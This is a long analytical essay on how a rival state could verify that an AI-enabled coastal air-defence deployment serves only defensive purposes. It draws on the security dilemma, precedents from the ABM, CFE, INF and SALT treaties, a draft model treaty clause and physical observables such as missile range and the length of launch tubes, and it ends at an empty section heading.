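# Verifying that a military AI deployment serves only defensive functions

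## The claim to be verified and why states would want it

A military AI deployment is an AI model together with the sensors, software, communications and weapons attached to it at a declared place. A government may declare that such a deployment is purely defensive, meaning that it can only detect attacks, intercept them or harden targets against them. Verifying the declaration means giving a rival government good enough reason to believe it. This is an arms control problem, but it borrows heavily from computer security because much of what makes an AI system defensive or offensive is software.

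Very little of the equipment is specific to defence. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as planning, coding and image analysis, without being rebuilt for each. If it can tell an incoming missile from airliners, it can probably learn to find a rival's airfields in satellite images. Radars track outgoing aircraft as well as incoming ones, and the same network carries orders to attack and orders to defend.

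### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own protection often makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and everyone ends up with more weapons but no more security. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can arise even when no state plans to attack, because governments cannot be sure of each other's intentions. For example, a state may place air-defence missiles along its coast to protect its ports, but the neighbour across the water may see them as cover for an invasion, since a state with good air defences has less to fear from retaliation.

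The American political scientist Robert Jervis, in the 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether a state gains more security by spending a given sum on taking ground or on holding it. The second is whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. Where attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, even states content with what they have may have reason to strike first, and Jervis called that world doubly dangerous. Where defence has the advantage and the weapons differ visibly, the dilemma mostly disappears. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, states can still be safe, though they will keep suspecting each other. If attack has the advantage but the weapons differ, a state's purchases at least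 give others warning of its plans.

So whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart matters even to a state with excellent defences. Unless the two look alike, a state that buys only defensive weapons gives its neighbours evidence that it isn't planning a war, because a government planning one would have to buy offensive weapons.

### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the long-run effects of AI, thinks AI could move rivals from Jervis's worst world to the best one. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* sets out the choice facing two great powers as a table of payoffs. If both settle for defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble that Drexler writes as "±100?". On this account, governments end up seeking domination because they assume that stable mutual defence is technically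 impossible. Drexler argues that advanced AI would make it possible by letting states design and build enormous numbers of precisely constrained defensive weapons, along with the means of checking them.

Verification matters because each side gains a little by cheating on a partner who keeps the deal, getting 100 instead of 95. Suppose that cheating only restarts the arms race if the partner catches it in time, and that the race is worth zero, the midpoint of Drexler's gamble. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), which falls below 95 once *p* passes 5%. But Drexler concedes that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary", and deterring a government that valued victory at 200 would require a *p* above 52.5%. The partner will want a still higher *p*, since it stands to lose 100 each time it fails to catch cheating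 in time.

A note to Drexler's companion essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, rejects the idea that defence needs special "defense-dominant" technology to gain the advantage. That idea assumes attackers and defenders deploy on roughly the same scale, and Drexler expects AI-run industry to make huge imbalances possible. Interceptors that do poorly one against one may do very well when they outnumber attacking missiles fifty to one. But the same factories could make attack missiles at the same rate. The imbalance lasts only while each side can see that the other is building defences, so in this scheme Jervis's first variable depends on the second.

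Drexler asserts in a note to *Coercive Cooperation* that "verification systems can distinguish defensive from offensive forces", but gives no procedure for doing so and no example of a measurement that would separate the two. The companion essay lists AI-enabled defence and verification among the topics for study, which is a fair description of where they stand. Drexler also counts "extensive technological continuity from offensive to defensive applications" as an advantage, because arms makers could switch to defence without scrapping their investments, but they could switch back just as easily. More capable AI would not remove this problem by itself, because if a permitted system and a prohibited one differ only in a file on a computer, even the most capable inspector needs access to that file.

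The gap also affects the diplomacy that Drexler recommends. The essay's title refers to pressing a reluctant rival towards a settlement that would serve the rival's own interests, and Drexler argues that a rival who understands the offer and still refuses it signals possible hostile intent. That inference holds only if the rival could have checked that the other side was keeping its word, because a government may also refuse out of caution when it cannot verify a deal.

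### Verification, provers and verifiers

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, takes that definition from United Nations bodies and warns that computer scientists use the same word for analysing whether software behaves as expected. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Engineers could prove that a missile battery's control program follows its specification, but the battery would still break a treaty if the specification included bombarding ports. A badly written program that misses half the aircraft it shoots at might still comply fully with the treaty.

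The prover is the party that must show it is complying, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks the claim. Harack, Trager and colleagues use these terms in *Verification for International AI Governance* and point out that some agreements put every member in both roles at once. They also distinguish unilateral checks, which a verifier makes without help, by satellite or espionage, from cooperative checks, which need the prover to take part, for instance by admitting inspectors. Unilateral checks are sometimes enough. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up.

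Unilateral verification is of limited use for AI. Satellite images can show how many launchers are on a coast, but not what software is running on a computer in a concrete shelter, and Harack and colleagues conclude that one state cannot reliably observe another's computing. The state making the claim therefore has to grant some access, but access that shows compliance can also reveal secrets useful in an attack (the transparency-security tradeoff). Partly for that reason, Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the hardest to verify of the agreements they studied.

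### An example: 200 launchers on a coast

In a hypothetical case, a state declares 200 launchers at air-defence sites along its coast and says they can only be used for defence. Each site has a radar, a stock of interceptors (missiles that destroy aircraft or other missiles in flight), a command computer running an adapted general-purpose model, and a link to the national command network. The declaring state is the prover, and its neighbour across the water is the verifier.

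When something flies towards the coast, the site works as a chain:

radar → model → command software → launcher and interceptor

The radar turns echoes into tracks, each with a position, a speed and a heading. The model sorts the tracks into airliners, birds, drones and missiles, ranks the dangerous ones and proposes which to engage and when. The command software checks the proposal against its rules, which may require an officer's approval, and turns it into a launch order. The launcher and its interceptor are the effector, the part of the system that acts on the world. The network link brings in orders, tracks from distant radars and software updates, and sends out the site's own radar picture.

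Each link has an offensive use. The radar could watch over the prover's bombers on their way out. The model could plan a raid if given different instructions, and the command software might accept a harbour's coordinates as readily as an aircraft's. Some of the stored missiles might be able to hit ships. A site could also assist an attack without firing anything, if its model picked targets and sent them over the network to bombers based elsewhere. Inspectors who looked only at the launchers would miss this.

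### Why "this system cannot attack" is hard to prove

Harack and colleagues set aside agreements that are solely about intentions, because an agreement is verifiable, even in theory, only if keeping or breaking it leaves evidence that others could discover. By that standard, "These launchers are meant for defence" is unverifiable, while "These launchers cannot attack" is verifiable in theory because it concerns what the equipment can do. But the second claim is negative, which puts a disproportionate burden on whoever has to prove it.

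A prover can show that a site is able to shoot down a drone by doing it once. Showing that the site cannot strike a ship is harder, because the prover has to rule out an attack with any missile that fits the launcher, under any instruction someone could give the model and any order the command software would accept. If there were 4 possible missile loads, 50 kinds of order and 1,000 situations worth trying, testing every combination would take 200,000 trials, and they would all have to be repeated after a software update. Even if the system never attacked during testing, inspectors could not be sure that it was incapable of attacking, because it might attack only after receiving a code that they never sent.

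A state can make narrow claims that inspectors could settle by checking a physical feature or a path for commands. It might claim that no missile at the site can reach the neighbour's shore, or that orders reach a launcher only by one stated route. Many experts, according to Mittelsteadt, have considered only the sweeping claim, and to them verification looks impossible. They reason that any uninspected part of a weapon could hide a program that controls the rest, so inspectors must see all of the software, which no military will allow. Whether a list of narrow claims is enough to establish that a deployment is "defensive" depends on how the treaty defines the word, and past attempts to define defensive arms have gone badly.

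A verifier also does not need certainty. Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, set out the standard Mittelsteadt adopts: if the other side breaks the treaty in a "militarily significant way", the verifier should find out "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and money can find a way to cheat, but adds that a check that falls short of Nitze's standard is still useful if it leaves a potential cheater unsure of escaping detection.

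Nitze's standard comes down to a comparison of times. Conversion time is how long the prover needs to turn a permitted system into a prohibited one. The time to detect the change, plus the time to respond, has to be shorter:

detection time + response time < conversion time

Suppose that refitting the coastal launchers with land-attack missiles takes 60 days, inspectors visit every site once every 30 days, and the neighbour needs 20 days to disperse its aircraft and reinforce its ports. In the worst case, the refit starts just after a visit and the inspectors find it 30 days later. The neighbour is then ready on day 50, ten days before the refit is complete, so the standard is met. But if the prover can load a new model in an hour, no schedule of visits will catch that change in time. The verifier then needs either continuous evidence of what is running or a physical limit that software cannot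 remove.

The meaning of "militarily significant" also changes. If one launcher out of 200 were refitted, the neighbour could tolerate the breach while it complained, and inspectors would have more chances to notice as crews worked through the other 199. But an operator can send a software change over the network to all 200 at once, so the violation may be large from the start.

### Where diplomacy stands

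Governments were discussing military AI at the highest level in late 2026, but mostly not whether a deployment was purely defensive. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent referred at different points to "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The difference is large for an air-defence site, where firing an interceptor is certainly a military decision but perhaps not a major action. Bessent described no inspection, and neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

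Even perfect verification of a rule on human involvement would not show whether a coastal battery is purely defensive. An officer could approve every launch and aim each one at a harbour, while a battery that fires automatically but can hit only incoming missiles does not threaten anyone across the water.

The other forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which holds that existing law already covers these weapons.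 By a civil society count, 98 states were in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the word "negotiate" was still in the draft at about two in the morning on the last night but had been replaced by "elaborate" by half past three. An expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

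The expert group's earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives some idea of what such an instrument might contain. It has no separate category for defensive systems, although it leaves room to exclude some types of weapon later. A few of its provisions would suit a coastal battery well, including limits on the types of target, the number of engagements and the area in which a weapon may operate. But the draft provides for no outside inspectors. Each state would carry out its own legal reviews, investigate incidents through "internal mechanisms", and share its practices with others if it chose to. The group changed the text before adopting its final report in September 2026. Its chair summarised the agreed elements at a preparatory meeting that month, and the summary, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not mention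 inspection. At the same meeting Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, which would leave an inspector with no common standard to apply.

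## Writing a definition of "defensive" that an inspector can check

Governments tried to sort weapons into offensive and defensive at the disarmament conference that the League of Nations opened in Geneva in February 1932. In April the delegates agreed to look for the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defences or most threatening to civilians. They asked technical commissions for land, sea and air to name these weapons, but the commissions failed. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. British and American delegates thought battleships defensive and submarines offensive, while countries with weaker navies thought the reverse. Germany offered a list of the weapons that the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it to own.

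National interest explains much of this, but the question was also badly put. A tank can lead an invasion or help throw one back, so no amount of expertise could have placed "the tank" on one side of the line. A rule has a better chance if it concerns something narrower than a whole class of weapon. For the 200 launchers on the coast, a treaty could draw the line in four places:

| Rule about | Possible wording for a coastal site | What an inspector would examine |
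|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | "The site exists to defend the coast." | Orders, manuals, design papers, the model's instructions |
| Capability | "No missile at the site can reach the neighbour's shore." | Missiles, test flights, trials of the model |
| Configuration and location | "The site is on the coast and has no link to any bomber base." | Positions, cables, installed software, nearby stores |
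| Use | "The site fires only at approaching aircraft and missiles." | Firing logs, radar records, exercises |

### Declared purpose

Governments agree easily on purposes because doing so requires very little of them. A prover can comply in form by describing its site in the right terms and changing nothing else. Inspectors may read the orders and manuals, but the prover wrote them and may keep another set. In an AI system, the declared purpose may be only a paragraph of instructions to the model, which an operator can replace in a minute.

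Some rules about purpose have still held. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on blinding lasers as a success. The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and does not limit a laser's power. But they also conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and militaries value a laser for blinding soldiers far less than a missile that can sink ships.

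American policy on autonomous weapons also relies on purpose. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some weapons for local defence. An operator must supervise these weapons, and they may select and engage only materiel (equipment, not people). Their task must be to defend a manned installation, ship or vehicle by intercepting attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. The weapon does not have to be at the site it protects, so a networked coastal battery could qualify.

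These conditions are sensible, but the exemption applies to weapons "intended to be used" in this way. It sets no limit on range and doesn't require that the launcher be unable to fire at a harbour. The Department of Defense can accept this because it is checking its own programmes and requires officials to document each exemption. A rival government can't check American intentions in this way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already act with full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy restrict them. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself but reportedly waits for an operator to approve each strike. A foreign inspector couldn't tell from examining the drone whether that policy was in force.

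The wording may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (formerly Defense), still showed the January 2023 text. A treaty that borrowed the exemption would therefore rely on wording that one of its parties reviews every year.

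### Capability

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) avoided the 1932 quarrel by never calling a weapon offensive. Its preamble set the aim of removing the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe, and its binding articles limited types of equipment. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty defined a battle tank as an armoured fighting vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes empty and carried a gun of at least 75 mm that could rotate 360 degrees. Inspectors could settle most disputes over this definition by weighing and measuring the vehicle. Soviet negotiators wanted to exclude air-defence fighters as defensive, but NATO objected that fighters can also carry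 bombs, and the treaty counted them.

A prover can evade a physical definition by building something just outside it. Lamberth and Scharre recount that before the First World War, governments had outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically allowed.

The closest precedent for air defence comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range "strategic" missiles. It left both sides free to build defences against shorter-range "theatre" missiles, so long as these could not also stop strategic ones. By the 1990s theatre defences had improved enough that the two sides needed a dividing line. They drew it in the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), named after the body that handled disputes under the treaty. An interceptor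 fell on the permitted side if, during testing, it met three conditions:

- it flew no faster than 3 km/s;
- its target flew no faster than 5 km/s;
- its target had a range of no more than 3,500 km.

The two limits on targets are nearly equivalent. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, a missile needs about 5.2 km/s to travel 3,500 km by the most efficient path, and about 7.2 km/s to travel 10,000 km. Tests against only the slower missile don't show that a defence can stop the faster one. The limit on the interceptor's speed restricts the area it can protect, since at 3 km/s it travels at most 300 km in 100 seconds.

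The Standing Consultative Commission also closed some obvious loopholes. If a party tested a missile even once against a ballistic target, the missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches. Any interceptor based in space counted as faster than 3 km/s, whatever its speed. But the limits applied to tests, so a prover could have designed an interceptor to stop strategic missiles, tested it only against slow targets and relied on simulation for the rest. That loophole would be wider for an AI model, because the prover could run it through a million simulated engagements without an outsider noticing.

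The rule was looser for faster interceptors, which were the harder cases. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) kept the limits on targets and banned interceptors in space, but set no speed limit for interceptors on land, at sea or in the air. It relied instead on the principle that theatre defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force. The American study *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* explains that each country would have decided for itself whether its faster systems complied with the ABM Treaty.

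Neither statement took effect. Both depended on a memorandum that would have made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joint successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty. Russia approved the 1997 agreements in early 2000, according to the Arms Control Association, but the US Senate never ratified the memorandum (SIPRI, *Ballistic missile defence*). The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, after the United States withdrew (date from NTI). Rivals can therefore agree on a numerical boundary between two kinds of defence, but this one was never tested in practice.

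### Configuration and location

In the 1980s a group of mostly West German and Danish researchers argued that the character of a single weapon matters less than what the whole force can do. They wanted armies that were structurally unable to attack, an approach known as "non-offensive defence". Horst Afheldt, for example, proposed covering West Germany with small teams carrying anti-tank missiles, each responsible for its own patch of ground. These teams could have destroyed many tanks, but they would have lacked the massed armour, bridging equipment and supply columns that an invasion needs. An inspector would check that the force had none of this equipment.

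Anders Boserup, a Danish member of the school, and others expressed the goal for two states, A and B, as a pair of inequalities:

A's defence > B's offence, and B's defence > A's offence

Both can be true at once, so neither side has to be weaker than the other. Mikhail Gorbachev took a step towards this in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with assault units trained to cross rivers. Critics replied that an army that cannot advance also cannot retake lost ground.

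A definition can also restrict where a system is deployed. The original ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. The areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart, with no more than 100 launchers in each, so that neither side could join them into a shield for the whole country. Satellites could check whether each side complied with most of these limits.

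The prover can evade such a rule by keeping the missing part nearby. It might store strike missiles in a depot an hour's drive from the launchers, or lay a cable to a bomber base and unplug it on inspection days. A rule about configuration is therefore more useful the longer it takes to convert to offensive use. Converting Afheldt's infantry would have been slow, since a country cannot raise tank divisions in a week, but the prover can very quickly convert a site whose harmlessness depends on which model is installed.

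### Use

A rule about use forbids certain acts but does not restrict the equipment. The prover can formally comply until the day it attacks, so the first breach may also be the start of the war. Inspectors would then detect the breach too late to meet Nitze's standard.

Rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances have also generally held up worse in wartime than complete bans, according to Lamberth and Scharre. The law of the sea once required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried at first to obey in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany refrained for a time from bombing each other's cities. That restraint ended after German crews strayed off course in August 1940 and bombed central London by mistake.

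A rule about use is more helpful if it also covers exercises, which take place in peacetime. If crews at a coastal site practise against floating targets, the neighbour can see that and complain before anyone is hurt.

### Which kinds of technology states have managed to control

How well these rules can work also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, explains success and failure in arms control by two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on its physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, where and how the owner deploys it, and how quickly the owner can convert it. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and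 each inspection gives away more information when integration is high, because the inspected item shares parts or premises with so much else.

They sorted 29 episodes in the history of weapons technology by these properties:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Air defence, aircraft: agreements checked by intelligence or limited inspection |
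| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone", with almost no agreements |

Five episodes fell in the dead zone, and only one produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. The sample is small, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the episodes themselves, but the archives support their account in some detail. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, American officials thought they would need inspections because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. They then judged that inspections would reveal too much about their own satellites.

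A technology can also move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Those differences arose for other reasons, but a treaty could create them deliberately by requiring a prover to make its defensive equipment look different from offensive equipment.

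Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would have to see a system's code to tell that it is military, but they expect states to refuse to show it because so many other systems will use similar code. They suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, but concede that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

That forecast is too sweeping for the coastal sites. The data behind it exclude technologies that only enable or improve weapons, as AI mostly does, so the forecast rests on theory rather than on past attempts to control similar technologies. The theory also concerns the line between military and civilian uses. A coastal battery is clearly military, but its neighbour wants to know whether it can attack. The evidence on that is mixed, because the battery's model can be converted quickly but its launchers can't.

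A treaty that tried to limit "military AI" would probably fail. A rule about an air-defence battery's missiles, position and orders has better precedents. States have agreed to limits on air defence, though they restricted what inspectors could do. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and under the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, only in certain zones. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) restricted when and where inspectors could go.

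### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a strike on an enemy launcher that is about to fire. Such a strike is defensive in purpose, and it is efficient. One missile might destroy a launcher holding four, whereas stopping those four in flight could take eight interceptors, two for each missile. But a weapon that can hit a launcher 200 km inland can also hit an airfield there. A rule about use would depend on whether the launcher really was about to fire, and the evidence for that would be in the striking side's intelligence files. A checkable definition therefore has to exclude such strikes and allow effectors to engage only things already in flight, which means the prover gives up some real protection.

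Jamming a radar means drowning its echoes in radio noise. Jamming the radar in the nose of an incoming missile protects the target, but jamming a neighbour's air-defence radars opens a path for bombers. Directive 3000.09 doesn't distinguish between these uses, because it exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, regardless of who attacked first. A limit on the jammer's power can help distinguish them, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of distance. A jammer needs 225 times as much power to produce the same signal at 150 km as at 10 km. If the transmitter is also fixed to the ground, the prover can still jam a missile's radar in its last seconds of flight but can do little to radars across the water. Without that restriction, the prover could put the jammer on an aircraft and fly it closer, which would make the power limit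 useless.

The hardest case is a shield that can only intercept missiles. Suppose state B has 200 nuclear missiles and state A has a defence that can stop 20. If B attacks without warning, 180 get through and the shield makes almost no difference. If A strikes first and destroys 90% of B's missiles, the shield stops all 20 that B has left to retaliate with. The shield is therefore far more valuable to A if A starts the war, even though inspectors could examine every radar, interceptor and line of code in it and correctly find nothing capable of attack.

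In the 1990s, Russia feared that the United States might use theatre defences against Russian strategic missiles and so weaken Russia's deterrent, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*. The same concern applies to the coastal batteries, even without nuclear weapons.

One remedy is to limit how many missiles A's shield can stop. If it could stop only ten, ten of B's 20 surviving missiles would still get through, which may be enough to deter A. But such a shield would stop only 5% of a full attack, so it would be useful mainly against smaller powers. The other remedy is to limit A's offensive weapons or protect B's missiles better. If A's first strike could destroy only 30% of B's missiles, B would keep 140, and 120 would get past a shield that stops 20. Under Boserup's pair of inequalities, A's defence is safe for B only while B's defence also exceeds A's offence, so inspecting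 A's defences alone cannot establish that they are safe.

### A model clause for the coastal sites

CFE's method suits the coastal sites, with the purpose in the preamble and measurable limits in the articles. Suppose that the neighbour's shore is 150 km from the nearest launcher. The articles might then read:

1. The prover shall keep no more than 200 air-defence launchers on the coast, all at declared sites.
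2. No missile at a site, or stored within 50 km of one, shall be able to hit anything on land or water more than 100 km from its launcher. Refitting a site to fire such a missile shall take at least 60 days.
3. A launcher shall fire only on an order from the site's command software. The software shall refuse any target unless a declared radar is tracking it in the air, at more than 40 metres per second, within 75 km of the prover's coast.
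4. A site shall send radar tracks and target data only to other declared sites.
5. Jammers shall be fixed to the ground and shall stay within declared limits on power and frequency.
6. The prover shall give notice of every change to the missiles, command software or AI model before making it.
7. While it has more than 100 of these launchers, the prover shall base no more than 40 strike aircraft within 1,000 km of the neighbour's coast.

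The speed threshold rules out buildings and ships as targets, since no warship reaches 40 metres per second (144 km/h). It also rules out hovering helicopters and the slowest drones, so the prover would have to counter those with short-range guns. The 75 km limit stops the sites from shooting down the neighbour's aircraft over the neighbour's own airfields. The ceiling on strike aircraft addresses the shield objection and is the only article that inspectors could not check by visiting the sites.

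The limits on targets and data depend on software, and the limit on missile range is there in case the prover changes that software. Even if the prover replaced every program on the coast overnight, its missiles could not reach the neighbour's shore, though they could sink ships up to 100 km out and shoot down aircraft over the water.

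## Checking sensors, launchers and interceptors

An inspector can weigh a missile, measure a launch tube and note which way a radar faces without learning anything about the software. These features are useful evidence only if they are observables, meaning that they differ between permitted and prohibited systems. A good observable is closely tied to what the weapon can do and takes the prover a long time to change. Paint is a poor one because it has no bearing on what the weapon can do and is quick to change. The length of a launch tube is a good one if the prohibited missile is longer than the permitted one.

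| Observable | How inspectors can check it | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Weigh the missile with and without fuel, watch test flights | Strikes beyond a set distance | Strikes within that distance |
| Speed | Track test flights | Catching targets that are too fast for it | Higher speeds that the prover never tests |
| Payload | Weigh the missile, measure radiation | Heavy or nuclear warheads | Small explosive warheads, which suit either role |
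| Field of view | Note the antenna's size, height and direction | Tracking things behind it or below the horizon | Watching aircraft over the neighbour's territory |
| Mobility | Look for wheels or concrete foundations | Advancing with an army | Attacks from where it stands |
| Location | Satellite images | Reaching targets that are too far away | Anything the prover moves in later |
| Munitions that fit | Measure the launch tubes | Missiles that are too long or too wide | Every missile that does fit |

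### Range and speed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987) sets out two ways of determining a new missile's range. A ballistic missile's range was the longest distance its owner had tested it to, while a cruise missile's was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Other states can observe a test from outside the country, but a prover can deliberately keep its tests short. Calculating how far a missile could fly avoids that problem but requires more information about the missile.

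The INF Treaty also exempted any type of ballistic missile built and tested "solely" to hit targets in the air or in space. "Solely" matters because many air-defence missiles can also hit targets on land or water. South Korea based its first ballistic missile on the American Nike Hercules, an air-defence weapon. The US Navy sank an old frigate with an SM-6 air-defence missile in a 2016 test, and Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at Ukrainian cities. A treaty on the coastal sites could copy the INF wording, so that a type of missile would lose its exemption after a single test against a target on land or water.

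A simple calculation shows how hard it is to limit an interceptor's range. Suppose that the coastal interceptor weighs 700 kg at launch and 400 kg once its fuel is gone, and that its exhaust leaves at 2.3 km/s. The rocket equation gives its top speed:

2.3 km/s × ln(700 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.29 km/s

Without air resistance or lift, an object launched at speed *v* travels at most *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For this missile, that is about 169 km, and the neighbour's shore is only 150 km away. Air resistance would shorten the flight considerably, but the two governments could argue for years about how much. To guarantee from weight alone that the missile stays within the model clause's 100 km limit, the prover would have to keep its top speed below 0.99 km/s, so fuel could make up no more than 35% of the launch weight. The interceptor would then be slower and less effective.

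Another option is to limit the life of the battery that powers the missile's steering. At an average of 0.9 km/s, an interceptor reaches an aircraft 75 km away in 83 seconds, whereas a flight to the far shore would take more than two minutes. With a 90-second battery, the missile could still reach the aircraft but would be unguided for the end of any longer flight. Inspectors could test a few batteries chosen at random, and the prover would have to open every missile to replace them with longer-lasting ones. An unguided missile could still fall on a city, so this limit protects an airfield or a radar better than it protects civilians.

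### Counting warheads through a closed canister

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, but not the SS-25, a longer-range mobile missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls the two missiles "externally identical", but the treaty described a similarity in only one stage. It let each side produce a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. An inspector who could see the whole missile could therefore tell them apart, but a missile in the field stayed inside its canister.

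The two governments agreed to measure the neutrons that nuclear warheads give off, which pass through a canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and recorded the neutrons coming from each type of missile. The Soviet escorts confirmed these readings, which became the benchmarks. At later inspections the team measured each canister from outside. The missile counted as permitted if the reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were.

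A tolerance of 50% was probably adequate for telling one warhead from three. Suppose that a permitted missile, with one warhead, produces 100 counts in the detector and that three warheads produce three times as many. The inspectors would accept anything from 50 to 150, and a three-warhead missile would produce about 300. Random variation in a count of 100 is only about 10, so chance alone would almost never move a reading across either limit.

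The measurement might have passed an SS-20 carrying a single warhead, because the detector responded to warheads and not to the missile. The Soviet Union could also have shielded two of the three warheads, although too much shielding would have pushed the reading below the lower limit. Opening a canister at random guarded against both, but if one canister in nine had held an SS-20, a single opening would have had only an 11% chance of finding it. Inspectors stationed permanently at a Soviet missile plant provided a separate check.

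### Differences added on purpose

Where permitted and prohibited equipment look alike, a treaty can require the owner to make them look different. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, counted every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type towards a ceiling unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features indicating that it could not carry out a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to check these features by national technical means, such as satellites. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers in use as tankers and agreed to alter them in this way within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Removing the bomb bay doors and sealing the opening would be the sort of change required, since the aircraft could not drop bombs until someone undid the work.

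SALT II was less strict about which bombers carried long-range cruise missiles. For existing types, such as the American B-52, an "externally observable" difference was enough, even if it had no effect on what the aircraft could do. The United States added a curved fairing to the wing roots of B-52Gs that carried the missiles. Such a fairing only marks the aircraft, so a cheat could arm a bomber with the missiles and leave the fairing off. For the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft developed from a bomber, the negotiators required no alteration and agreed that it was a different type.

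SALT II never entered into force, so the tanker rule was never properly tested. The idea still suits the coastal launchers well. If the prover made its launch tubes too short for any land-attack missile, the neighbour could check them with a tape measure, and lengthening them would take months of work at every site. This works only if the interceptor is shorter than those missiles.

### Aegis Ashore: interceptors and cruise missiles in the same tubes

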